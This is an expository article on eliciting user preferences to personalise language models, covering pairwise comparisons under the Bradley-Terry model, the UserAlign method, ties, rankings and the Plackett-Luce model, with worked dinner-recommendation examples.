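# Rankings and free-text feedback for personalising language models: eliciting preferences beyond pairwise comparisons

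## How pairwise comparisons are used to personalise a language model

A large language model takes a piece of text, the prompt, and writes a reply, the response. It builds the response by drawing one word fragment after another from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can lead to many different responses. Personalisation means fitting those responses to one user's preferences rather than to an average over many people. The system must first learn what the user prefers, a step called preference elicitation. It usually does this through pairwise comparisons, in which it shows the user two responses to the same prompt and asks which is better.

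Pairwise comparison methods represent how much a given user likes a response as a number, called the response's utility. When developers train a model on this number, they call it a reward. A reward model, usually a modified language model, predicts the reward for any prompt and response. A system can observe a user's choices but can't observe utilities directly, so it needs a rule that links the two.

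*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban et al., 2025) provides the example used here, the prompt "What should I cook for dinner tonight?" Four of the paper's responses suggest one dish each: a vegetable risotto, a spicy chickpea curry, a ribeye steak, and chicken fajitas with a little jalapeño. Suppose that a user who eats mostly plants and dislikes heat has utilities of 1.5 for the risotto, 0.5 for the curry, −0.5 for the steak and −1.25 for the fajitas.

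### From choices to utilities

The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a positive strength, and the chance of choosing A over B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, sets out the form now in general use, in which the strength is e raised to the power of the utility u:

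P(A preferred to B) = e^u(A) / (e^u(A) + e^u(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B)))

The gap in utility between the risotto and the curry is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. Since e^−1 is about 0.37, the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.37), or a 73% chance that this user picks the risotto. The rest of the time, the user picks the curry despite liking it less. A gap of 2 (risotto against steak) gives 88%, and a gap of 0 gives 50%. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to all four utilities would change none of these predictions. Some papers, such as *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026), also multiply the gap by a separate number that represents the user's consistency. With a multiplier of 4, a gap of 1 gives 98%.

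A developer trains a reward model on such data by adjusting it until its scores, put through this formula, make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses no separate reward model and adjusts the language model itself. It raises the model's probability of writing the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measuring both probabilities against those of a frozen copy of the original model.

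### Fitting a population and fitting one user

Pairwise comparisons don't have to come from one person, and in ordinary training developers pool the choices of many annotators and fit a single reward model to them. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, gives the example of a pool in which 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with caveats. Training on the average then favours direct answers for everyone.

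Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if direct answers win 60% of the pooled comparisons, the fitted gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. A person who mildly prefers directness and chooses the other answer four times in ten would have the same gap, but if each annotator is consistent, nobody in the pool is like that. With an even split, the fitted gap is zero. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes this case with an example in which user A wants a formal reply, user B wants a casual one, and a shared reward model scores both replies about the same.

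In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested how well a population's preferences predict an individual's. For each question, they had a language model write one response that met a particular user's criteria and another that avoided them, then tested whether reward models could pick out the first. The reward models received no information about the user. The best of them, Gemini-3-Flash, was right 75.94% of the time in its best subject area, where guessing would give 50%. This figure probably slightly overstates how well population preferences predict individual ones. Human raters found both kinds of response good in general, but they scored the ones that met the user's criteria somewhat higher on accuracy and helpfulness, so a model could identify some of them by general quality alone.

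The formal change is small. In *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025) add the user u to the reward function, writing it as r(x, y, u), where x is the prompt and y is the response. The practical difficulty is getting enough data about each user. A population fit can draw on hundreds of thousands of choices, but Xie and colleagues point out that one user often interacts with a system too few times for it to learn much. One remedy is to use data from other users with similar tastes. Another is to learn more from each question, either by choosing it well or by letting the user give a more informative answer.

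### Other ways a user can answer

A forced choice between two responses is only one format among many. Here are the main ones, applied to the dinner prompt.

| Format | Example answer | Number of possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | "The risotto rather than the curry" | 2 |
| Tie or abstention | "Both are equally good", or "I can't say" | 4, counting the two ordinary choices |
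| Rating | "The risotto gets 4 out of 5" | 5 for each dish |
| Best-of-k choice | "Of these four, the risotto" | 4 |
| Top-m ranking | "Risotto first, curry second" | 12 |
| Full ranking | "Risotto, curry, steak, fajitas" | 24 |
| Comment | "The curry looks good but it's too hot for me" | open |
| Stated preference | "I don't eat meat and I avoid spicy food" | open |
| Edit of the response | The user deletes "spicy" and adds "with yoghurt" | open |

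The last column uses an idea from *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), which describes each kind of feedback as a choice from a set of possible answers. Choosing the risotto from four dishes ranks it above three others, whereas a pairwise choice ranks it above only one. A comment is about one response, while a stated preference is about the user and may apply to dinners the system has not suggested yet. The last three kinds count as free-text feedback because the user writes the words.

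Most of these formats are in everyday use. Lambert shows a tie button on Arena, a public site where visitors compare the answers of two models, and thumbs up and down in a demonstration by the research institute Ai2. Lambert also shows a grid of pictures in the image generator Midjourney, where the user's pick is a best-of-k choice. Annotators for Anthropic's early models could attach written notes to their comparisons. Users produce edits without being asked whenever they correct a draft, and *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) analyses several ways to train on these edits.

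*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that among closely matched pairs of models, the median share of ties in Arena votes was 21.1%. Without a tie button, those voters would have had to pick a model, and their choices would have been close to random. Rao and Kupper (1967) and Davidson (1970) extended the Bradley-Terry model to cover ties, each adding one parameter for how readily people declare a tie. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) reviews both versions. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to rankings.

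Even so, plain pairwise comparisons remain the default, with some justification. People generally find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good answer themselves. Pădurean and colleagues add that describing a complex taste takes effort and is often imprecise, and that nobody will read a thousand responses to pick the best. Anyone arguing for richer formats therefore has to show that they beat pairwise comparisons done well, not only comparisons between random pairs.

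### UserAlign: choosing the pairs carefully

UserAlign, the method that Pădurean and colleagues propose, uses pairwise comparisons well. It is meant for someone who wants one good answer to one question and will tolerate perhaps ten comparisons to get it. It selects from responses that the language model has already written and does not change the model's weights.

The method starts with a pool of responses, 20 in the main text tasks. The model (GPT-4o) writes ten of them from the prompt alone. For the other ten, it first lists different interests that a person asking the question might have, then writes one response for each. This second set matters because the first can be too uniform to suit every user. In the paper's dinner example, the first ten suggestions are nine chicken dishes and a shrimp pasta, so a vegetarian would find nothing suitable however many pairs they compared. The other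 ten include risotto, steak and Thai green curry.

Next, the system turns each response into a list of numbers, its features. The simplest version uses two features, the dish's spiciness and how plant-based it is, each running from −1 to 1. The more realistic text tasks use 64 unnamed features, which come from a ready-made model that converts sentences into numbers. UserAlign assumes that a user's utility is a weighted sum of the features, so learning the user's taste means learning the weights.

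Each of the four dinners has a value for heat and a value for plants, in that order: risotto (−1, 1), curry (1, 1), steak (−1, −1) and fajitas (0.5, −1). The user's true weights are −0.5 for heat and 1 for plants, so the risotto scores 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. The same calculation gives the utilities listed earlier for the other three dishes. The system doesn't know these weights, so it starts with every combination of weights up to a fixed overall size and rules out those that conflict with the user's answers.

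Before the user has answered any questions, the system has no reason to prefer one dish over another, so suppose it starts with the steak. It pairs the steak with the dish that could beat it by the most under some combination of weights not yet ruled out. At this stage, that is the curry, because its features differ most from the steak's. The user picks the curry, so the system rules out every combination in which the two weights add up to less than zero, which is half of them.

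The best estimate now has a positive weight on both heat and plants, so the curry ranks first. The risotto could still beat the curry by the most, if the user dislikes heat, so the system asks the user to choose between the two. The user picks the risotto, which also rules out every combination with a positive weight on heat. Under all the remaining combinations, the risotto is at least as good as the other three dishes, so the system returns it after two questions, without having asked about the fajitas.

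The system uses the same calculation to choose the challenger and to decide when to stop. At each step it works out the largest margin by which any other response might still beat the current favourite, and it stops once that margin is no larger than a threshold, ε. If ε is zero, it continues until no other response can beat the favourite. With a larger ε, it asks fewer questions but may miss a better response.

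### The assumption that users make no errors

Answers are uncertain under the Bradley-Terry model, but all this striking out treats each one as certain. Both questions in the example involve a utility gap of 1, so the user gives the expected answer to each with probability 0.73, and to both with probability only about 0.53.

Suppose the second answer goes wrong and the user picks the curry over the risotto. The system then strikes out every combination with a negative weight on heat, the true one included. It asks one more question, curry against fajitas, to which this user will most likely answer "curry". Then it stops and recommends a hot dish to someone who dislikes heat. The risotto never gets a second chance. (Should later answers contradict earlier ones so badly that nothing survives, the method falls back on its single best estimate, but here nothing looks contradictory.)

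Pădurean and colleagues knowingly assume that users' answers are free of error. They argue that this is realistic because users typically have clear and stable preferences in a short session about one task. They also have a practical reason not to use the more cautious version of their method, which allows for error. That version scores each combination of weights by how improbable it makes the user's answers, and keeps every combination whose score is within a certain allowance of the best score. It comes with a proof that, with 95% probability, the true weights are never discarded. But with 64 features the allowance is more than 660 points, and each answer can add at most about 3 points to a score. The cautious version therefore could not have ruled out any combination after 199 answers, the most that the researchers allowed.

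Their simulations support this. In a dinner task with 64 features, the cautious version used all 199 comparisons allowed, and its choice beat the default response 84.7% of the time. UserAlign reached 98.7% after an average of 19 comparisons. However, the users were simulated by GPT-4o-mini, which acted out a short description of a person with its randomness turned off, so they nearly fit the assumption by construction. In the two-feature version of the task, the researchers also simulated users who err as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, and UserAlign still did better than both the cautious version and random pairs. That result is more reassuring, although a problem with only two features is easy.

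### The study with 960 participants

Pădurean and colleagues tested UserAlign with 960 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant made 10 comparisons for a dinner-type question or 20 for an image request. Half the participants acted out a persona written by the researchers, and half answered according to their own tastes. UserAlign chose the pairs for half the participants. For the others, the system drew pairs at random and then fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the answers. At the end, each participant separately compared the selected response and a random response from the pool with the default, which the model gives with its randomness turned off.

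| Task and condition | UserAlign | Random pairs | Random response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food, own tastes, 10 comparisons | 85.8% | 76.7% | 43.8% |
| Food, persona, 10 comparisons | 89.2% | 78.3% | 44.2% |
| Images, own tastes, 20 comparisons | 82.4% | 79.2% | 42.3% |
| Images, persona, 20 comparisons | 90.0% | 81.5% | 46.9% |

Each figure is the share of participants who preferred that response to the default. The rows for people's own tastes matter most here, since a persona is simpler and tidier than a person. In the food task, 85.8% of participants preferred UserAlign's choice to the default, compared with 76.7% for random pairs.

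The biggest difference in that row, though, is between asking people for comparisons and not asking. Ten comparisons between random pairs raise the figure from 43.8% to 76.7%, and choosing the pairs deliberately adds another 9 points. With 120 participants in each group, the standard error of that 9-point difference is about 5 points, so the advantage is likely but not certain. For images and people's own tastes, the advantage is 3 points, which could easily be chance. UserAlign is ahead in all four rows, however, so its advantage is probably real. Real people with their own tastes also seem to benefit less than the simulations would suggest. Errors in their answers may be one reason, although the study didn't test for that.

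The comparison with the default is also a fairly weak test. Participants weren't asked whether they preferred any of the other dinners to the selected one, and those who preferred it to the default may well have liked another of the 20 even more.

Pădurean and colleagues list three limitations of their method: the pool of responses is fixed before the first question, the system starts afresh with each new prompt, and the only feedback is a choice between two responses. Other researchers have worked on the first two. *T-POP* (2025) presents a method that writes a new pair of responses each round, based on the user's choices so far. Puech and colleagues use earlier users' choices so that a new user doesn't start from nothing. They measure how far the displayed responses fall short of the user's best option, excluding the shortfall that is unavoidable when two different responses are shown.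 In a tutoring task with simulated students, their method reduced this shortfall by 44 to 48% compared with random pairs. Both methods still ask only which of two responses is better. To address this third limitation, Pădurean and colleagues suggest trying rankings and free-text input.

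## What a forced choice between two responses leaves out

A system can recover some of what a pairwise comparison leaves out by asking the user for more comparisons, and some by recording who gave each answer. No number of comparisons will recover the rest, because a choice between two responses can't express it. Anyone considering rankings or free text should work out which of these problems they have.

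### How much one answer can tell

A choice between two responses gives at most one bit of information, which is the amount in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely beforehand. It gives less if the system could have guessed the answer. Twenty responses have 20! possible orders, about 2.4 × 10^18, so identifying the right order takes about 61.1 bits, the base-2 logarithm of that number. Even a user who never errs must therefore make at least 62 comparisons to put 20 responses in order, if the system knows nothing about the responses. Finding only the favourite takes at least 19 comparisons, because each of the other responses has to lose at least once.

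UserAlign did well with ten comparisons because it uses features of the responses, so a user's choice of the curry also counts as evidence about other plant-based dishes.

Errors make each answer less informative. The user in the dinner example picks the risotto over the curry 73% of the time. If we knew that the utility gap between the two dishes was 1, but not which dish was better, a single answer would give us about 0.16 bits on average. More comparisons can make up for this, and so can a richer question. A full ranking of four dishes has 24 possible outcomes, so it can carry up to 4.6 bits, though it takes the user more effort.

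### Strength of preference

When asked to choose between a risotto and a curry, someone who slightly prefers the risotto and someone who can't eat the curry at all give the same answer. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) illustrate why this matters with two models. One fixes a dangerous error in a medical answer, while the other improves the style of two other answers. The second model wins on two prompts out of three, although the medical correction is worth far more. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only such choices can always find the model a person would prefer overall. The theorem concerns a single set of preferences, so the problem doesn't come from combining different people's preferences.

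The proof assumes that users choose without error, but the Bradley-Terry model allows for errors, and their frequency indicates how strong a preference is. The more consistently a user picks the risotto over the curry, the larger the gap in utility must be. Trade-offs also indicate which preferences are stronger. If a user who dislikes spicy food still picks the spicy curry over the steak, that suggests they care more about eating plant-based food than about avoiding heat.

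There is a little direct evidence that people are less consistent when their preferences are weaker. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared responses to their own past ChatGPT queries, and ten of them repeated 75 of the judgements three days later. They preferred the same response again 74% of the time when they had first called it "much" better, and 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly" better. With only ten people, this difference could be chance. The overall consistency of 68% also casts some doubt on UserAlign's assumption that users make no errors, although it is harder to be consistent over three days than within one short session.

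Estimating the strength of a preference from how often the user errs works best when the gap between responses is small. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a user picks the better response 99.3% of the time when the gap is 5 and 99.995% of the time when it is 10. Nobody will answer the same question often enough to tell those rates apart. Whitfill and Slocum give the example of a spelling mistake and a piece of dangerous medical advice, either of which people would reject nearly every time. A system could instead estimate a large gap by adding up smaller ones between intermediate responses, but only if the formula holds at every step. Most datasets also contain just one answer per pair, so there are no repeats to learn from.

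It may be easier to ask people how strongly they prefer one response. Whitfill and Slocum had five annotators say how much they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one, for more than 25,000 pairs. The annotators reported that this took roughly 6 to 10% longer than a plain choice. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices alone. Some of that advantage is unsurprising, since only the first model had seen any amounts. The money was also hypothetical. Still, a scale from "much better" to "slightly better" would take a user very little effort.

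### Reasons, and wishes that neither response meets

A choice also doesn't show the user's reason for it. A user who picks the curry over the steak may want something plant-based, spicy or cheap. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined pairs of responses on which annotators disagreed, in two datasets. Length played a part in 38% of the disagreements in one dataset and 44% in the other, and formatting in 20% and 32%. The shares for all the causes add up to well over 100%, because two responses often differ in several ways. With enough varied pairs, a system can separate these causes, provided its features include the one that matters. If price isn't among the features, no number of comparisons will show that the user wants to save money.

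The user may also want neither response. Suppose the person in the dinner example would only accept a dinner with a utility of at least 0, which rules out both the steak (−0.5) and the fajitas (−1.25). A forced choice between them still yields "steak" 68% of the time, and training on that answer makes a model more likely to suggest steak, relative to fajitas, to someone who eats mostly plants. More answers don't help, because the Bradley-Terry model depends only on gaps between utilities, not on their overall level.

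A "both are bad" button lets voters say that neither response is good enough, which a forced choice between the two cannot record. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) describe such a vote as one where the better response falls below the voter's threshold. They studied about 1.26 million votes on Arena between models that did not change, and voters chose "both are bad" about 17% of the time.

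However, the threshold for voting "both are bad" changes over time. In fourteen pairs of models that voters judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024, when the data were densest. A system that stores a user's answers should therefore record the date of each "both are bad" vote and give less weight to old ones. Old comparisons probably stay reliable for longer.

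Even with this button, the system learns only that its suggestions failed, not what to suggest instead. If the user wants a dinner without nuts that takes 15 minutes and the pool has none, the system can write new responses and try again, as T-POP does, but it has to guess what to change.

### Three explanations for an even split

When a system pools answers from many people, a further question is what their disagreement means. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out how much of this a forced choice can reveal. They suppose that each person, if free to answer in any way, would sometimes choose A, sometimes choose B and sometimes do neither, for example by calling a tie or declining to compare. A person's lean is their chance of choosing A minus their chance of choosing B, so it runs from −1 to 1. Three quantities then describe a population's view of one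 pair:

- The average direction, μ, is the mean lean.
- The lasting disagreement, τ, is the variance of the lean from person to person.
- The non-binary share, α, is the average chance of choosing neither.

Saravanan and colleagues assume that people who would have chosen neither response toss a fair coin when forced to choose. The share of answers for A is then (1 + μ)/2. This formula doesn't include τ or α, so an even split shows only that μ is zero, which is consistent with three quite different populations.

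| Population behind a 50/50 split | τ | α | Same person gives the same answer twice | Share who abstain if they can |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is alike and answers erratically | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| Two equal camps, each with a firm preference | 1 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 1 | 50% | 100% |

A developer can average out erratic answers, but should personalise for a population split into two camps. Neither averaging nor personalising helps much when nobody minds which response they get.

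Asking each person the same question twice reveals the camps, because their members give the same answer both times. The rate at which two different people disagree, minus the rate at which one person disagrees with their own earlier answer, equals τ/2. In the earlier example of a pool that splits 60/40 between direct answers and answers with caveats, two people picked at random disagree 48% of the time. If each person always gives the same answer, the difference is 48 percentage points and τ is 0.96. If everyone has the same mild preference, choosing direct answers 60% of the time, people also contradict themselves 48% of the time and τ is zero.

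Showing people the same pair again can't distinguish erratic answers from indifference, since repeated answers would agree half the time in either case. An abstain button can, because it lets people say they have no preference. Without that option, a 60/40 split in favour of direct answers could come from a pool in which 20% firmly prefer them and 80% don't care. The paper's guarantees for choosing the right treatment also require 16 times as many repeated pairs as answers with an abstain option, although these are worst-case figures.

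The mathematics is sound given its assumptions, but all the experiments are synthetic. Saravanan and colleagues generated the answers from the same constructions they use in their proofs, so the results confirm the formulas but are not evidence of how people behave. Real users may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would look like lasting disagreement. They may also favour the response on the left when they don't care. The paper also covers this case. If the coin has an unknown bias, even μ is uncertain, and a 60/40 split could come from people with no preferences.

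Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point to decades of survey research in which people answered questions on which they had no opinion. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common way to train a model on people's judgements.) They also examined two existing datasets and found that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Harmfulness is harder to judge than everyday choices such as what to have for dinner, and they accept that people often do have stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

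When a single user picks each of two responses equally often, the cause may be indifference or erratic answers. The difference hardly matters for choosing between the responses, since neither is the better choice. It matters more for choosing the next question, because an indifferent user gains nothing from seeing the same pair again.

### Recording ties

A tie button needs a model that can use it. The Rao-Kupper model requires a response to win by a margin, and otherwise the user is likely to call a tie:

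P(A preferred to B) = e^u(A) / (e^u(A) + ν e^u(B))

P(B preferred to A) has the same form with A and B swapped, and the remaining probability goes to a tie. The parameter ν sets how readily the user calls a tie. At ν = 1 the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry, and at ν = 3 two equally good responses tie half the time. With ν = 3, the user in the dinner example would choose the risotto 48% of the time, choose the curry 11% of the time and call a tie 42% of the time, after rounding. The main difference in Davidson's model is that, when the user doesn't call a tie, the odds of choosing the risotto over the curry are the same as under Bradley-Terry.

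Developers often discard ties instead. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) found a reason to do so in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*. Adding near-equal pairs to ordinary DPO, with one response labelled the winner, made translations and summaries worse. Versions of DPO built on the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models avoided that loss by treating the same pairs as ties. The researchers chose the near-equal pairs using automatic scores, so this is not yet evidence about ties that users report. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024) built a similar method in *TODO*. They give an example from a widely used dataset that labels one answer the winner even though GPT-4 had scored both 8.5.

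A tie doesn't always mean that two options are equally good in general. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that, in a sample of 3,000 Arena votes, draws were more common for very easy questions and for questions with an objective answer. In the full set of about 106,000 votes, the gap between the two models' ratings made little difference to how often votes were draws. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, by contrast, reports a clear correlation across pairs of models, with more ties between closely matched models. Both could be right, since averaging hundreds of votes can reveal an effect too small to notice in any one vote. This is less of a problem for personalisation, because the aim is to learn about these two responses and this user, and a tie is direct evidence about both.

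### What training on anonymous comparisons favours

A system that personalises still needs a starting point for users who haven't answered anything yet. A natural choice is the response with the highest average utility across users. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that even unlimited anonymous comparisons can't identify that response when there are two or more user types, meaning groups whose members share the same utilities.

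Suppose that 70% of users prefer the curry to the risotto by a utility gap of 1, and 30% prefer the risotto by a gap of 5. The curry wins 51.4% of the comparisons, but the average gap is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8, so the risotto is better on average. Now suppose that all users are alike and prefer the curry by a gap of about 0.055. The curry again wins 51.4% of the comparisons, but it is also better on average. The recorded answers are the same in both cases, so no method can use them to determine which dish to recommend.

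According to *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), when no set of utilities fits the choices exactly, Bradley-Terry training still produces a ranking by finding the closest approximation to them. Shirali and colleagues show that, with enough data, DPO ranks responses by their Borda count, the chance that a randomly chosen user prefers the response to a randomly chosen alternative from the dataset. Their example has three equally common types of user, who disagree about how long a summary should be.

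| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Utility for type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Utility for type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Wins against the other two | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

The medium summary has the lowest average utility but the highest Borda count, so DPO favours it. Type A likes long summaries far more than medium ones, but each win counts the same however large the gap. In every comparison, two types slightly prefer the medium summary, which gives it a narrow lead in the Borda count.

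The Borda count also depends on which alternatives the developer included. Shirali and colleagues estimated utilities from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center opinion surveys, then varied how often each option would appear in comparisons. This could change the ranking for 306 of the questions and the top choice for 136.

In practice the loss may be modest. In a test with three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short or medium-length responses, a reward model trained on anonymous answers agreed with average utility on 89.6% of test pairs. Training only on labels that all three types agreed on raised this to 93.9%. A developer can also get part of the benefit with much less information. If the data record which pairs of answers came from the same person, a method can estimate how much utility gaps vary between people and correct DPO for that variation. The repeated questions of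 Saravanan and colleagues provide the same kind of information, and a developer can collect it simply by storing a user number with each answer.

### Comparisons from one known user

When a system knows that all the answers come from one person, it avoids the problem of averaging over people. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a single user's Borda count orders responses by their utility to that user, so DPO ranks them correctly given enough data. The system no longer has to distinguish disagreement between groups of users from noise, and repeated or overlapping comparisons reveal smaller differences in utility. One user still gives few answers, but well-chosen pairs and data from similar users can reduce this shortage.

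Pairwise comparisons are likely to be enough when the system only has to pick from a pool that already contains something the user would like, and when its features capture what the user cares about. UserAlign's dinner task is close to this case. A developer can easily check the first condition by adding "no preference" and "both are bad" buttons to the existing question. If a user often presses "no preference", the pairs are too similar or the choice doesn't matter to them, and the system should show more varied responses or stop asking. If they keep pressing "both are bad", the pool lacks responses they would like, and ranking its contents more precisely won't help. The system then needs new responses, and the quickest way to find out what they should contain may be to let the user describe what they want.

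## Asking for a ranking and fitting a user's utilities to it

If the pool already contains responses the user would like, a system can learn more from each question by asking for a ranking. The designer chooses k, the number of responses to show, and m, the number the user puts in order. When m is 1, the user only names a favourite, and when m is k − 1, the user gives a full ranking, because the one remaining response must come last.

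### What a ranking is worth in comparisons

Naming the favourite of four dishes carries at most 2 bits, compared with 4.6 for a full ranking. A full ranking also implies six pairwise results (risotto over curry, risotto over steak and so on), but these carry less information than six independent answers because some follow from others. If the user puts the risotto above the curry and the curry above the steak, the risotto must be above the steak. Six separate comparisons could come out in 64 ways, but only 24 of those form a consistent order.

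The errors in the six results are also correlated. If the user misreads the chicken fajitas as a vegetable dish, they may rank the fajitas above both the steak and the curry. In separate comparisons, the user would look at the fajitas afresh each time and might notice the mistake. If a user likes three dishes equally, a given dish will come first in a third of rankings, but it would beat both others in separate comparisons only a quarter of the time.

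*A Unified Analysis of Likelihood-based Estimators in the Plackett-Luce Model* (Han and Xu, 2023) derives formulas for how precisely a set of answers determines each utility. The last column below uses these formulas to give a fairer count, in units of one pairwise comparison, for responses that the user likes about equally.

| Answer | Possible answers | Maximum information | Worth in pairwise comparisons |
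|---|---|---|---|
| One pairwise comparison | 2 | 1 bit | 1 |
| Best of four | 4 | 2 bits | 1.5 |
| Top two of four, in order | 12 | 3.6 bits | 2.8 |
| Full ranking of four | 24 | 4.6 bits | 3.8 |
| Six separate comparisons | 64 | 6 bits | 6 |

Ranking four responses gives nearly as much information as four pairwise comparisons, while choosing only the favourite gives as much as one and a half. By the same formulas, choosing the best of k responses is equivalent to 2(1 − 1/k) comparisons, so even a choice from a hundred gives less information than two comparisons. When many responses are about equally good, each is rarely chosen, and the choice doesn't show how the user would rank the rest.

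*Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (Saha and Gopalan, 2018) considers a system that must put n items in nearly the right order by asking about k of them at a time. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must order every pair correctly unless their strengths differ by less than ε. The paper proves that if the user names only the best item each time, the number of questions needed grows in proportion to (n/ε²) ln(n/δ). This expression doesn't contain k, so larger sets reduce the number of questions by at most a constant factor. If the user ranks the top m items instead, the number of questions falls by a factor of m. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) shows that the corresponding expression also doesn't contain k when the system only has to find the user's favourite item and the user names only the best item each time.

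These proofs assume that answers follow the Plackett-Luce model exactly, that utilities stay fixed, and that the system can choose each set after seeing the earlier answers. They treat the items as unrelated, so an answer about the curry is no evidence about other plant-based dishes. They also cover the worst case, in which many items are nearly tied. Larger sets do help when the differences are clear and the user never errs. Each best-of-four choice then eliminates three responses, so finding the favourite among 20 takes seven questions instead of 19 pairwise comparisons.

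The theorems help show how the number of questions scales, but they don't give a practical number to ask a person. For 20 responses in groups of four, with ε = 0.1 and a 95% guarantee, one of Saha and Gopalan's algorithms would show the user each group more than 1.6 million times.

People's memory and attention limit k. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) cite advice from Saaty and Ozdemir to ask for preferences over no more than seven options. A full ranking of seven equally good responses gives as much information as about 8.8 separate pairwise comparisons, although it implies 21. The limit is probably lower for longer responses, since a user could rank seven one-line dinner suggestions more easily than seven essays.

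Users can also rank objectives instead of responses. In *Provably Efficient Personalized Multi-Objective Bandits with Proactive Conversational Queries* (2026), they rank as many or as few as they like each time. For dinner, a user might answer "plant-based first, then mild, then cheap". The ranking also applies to dishes the system has not suggested yet, but this method only works if the designer has included the objectives that matter to the user.

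### The Plackett-Luce model

Fitting utilities to a ranking requires a way to calculate how probable each possible ranking would be under any given utilities. The Plackett-Luce model provides one, combining a choice rule that Duncan Luce published in 1959 with Robin Plackett's 1975 work on rankings.

As in the Bradley-Terry model, each response has a positive strength w, equal to e^u. The probability that the user picks a response as the best of a set is its strength divided by the sum of the strengths of all responses in the set. Under this rule, the odds of choosing A over B don't depend on which other responses are in the set, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

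The model treats a ranking as a series of such choices. The user picks the best of all the responses, sets it aside, picks the best of the rest, and continues until one is left. For four responses, the probability of the order A, B, C, D is:

P(A, B, C, D) = w(A) / (w(A) + w(B) + w(C) + w(D)) × w(B) / (w(B) + w(C) + w(D)) × w(C) / (w(C) + w(D))

Suppose A, B, C and D have strengths 4, 2, 1 and 1. The strengths total 8, so A comes first with probability 4/8. The other three have a total strength of 4, so B comes next with probability 2/4. C and D are equally strong, so C beats D with probability 1/2. The order A, B, C, D therefore has probability 4/8 × 2/4 × 1/2 = 0.125. A user who ranked at random would produce it with probability 1/24, or about 0.042. The reverse order (D, C, B, A) has probability 1/8 × 1/7 × 2/6, or about 0.006.

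If the user ranks only their top m responses (a top-m ranking), the product stops after m factors. The chance that the user puts A first and B second is 4/8 × 2/4 = 0.25, and the chance that they put A first is 0.5. With only two responses, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model.

The user in the dinner example would rank the four dishes in the true order of their utilities only 28% of the time. One ranking is good evidence, but a system that treated it as certain would usually have at least one pair of dishes in the wrong order.

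*Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) describes the same model in another way. The user's impression of each response is its utility plus a random error, and the user sorts the responses by these impressions. If the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the rankings have exactly the Plackett-Luce probabilities. Each response has only one error per ranking, so all the implied pairs that include that response share its error.

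### Fitting rewards to a ranking

A reward model gives each response a score, r, which takes the place of u in the formula. Training lowers the negative logarithm of the probability of the order that the user gave:

loss = the sum over the ranked places of [ln(total e^r of the responses at this place or below) − r of the response at this place]

In the example, all three factors are 1/2, so the loss is 3 × 0.69 = 2.08. Each training step changes the scores to make the observed order more probable. At each place, the user's choice gets an upward push equal to one minus its predicted probability, and every other response not yet ranked gets a downward push equal to its own predicted probability. The table shows the total pushes when the current strengths are 4, 2, 1 and 1.

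| What the user gave | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best only: A | +0.5 | −0.25 | −0.125 | −0.125 |
| Top two: A, B | +0.5 | +0.25 | −0.375 | −0.375 |
| Full ranking: A, B, C, D | +0.5 | +0.25 | +0.125 | −0.875 |

The largest push in the table is on D after a full ranking. Much of it comes from the user's last choice, which put C above D.

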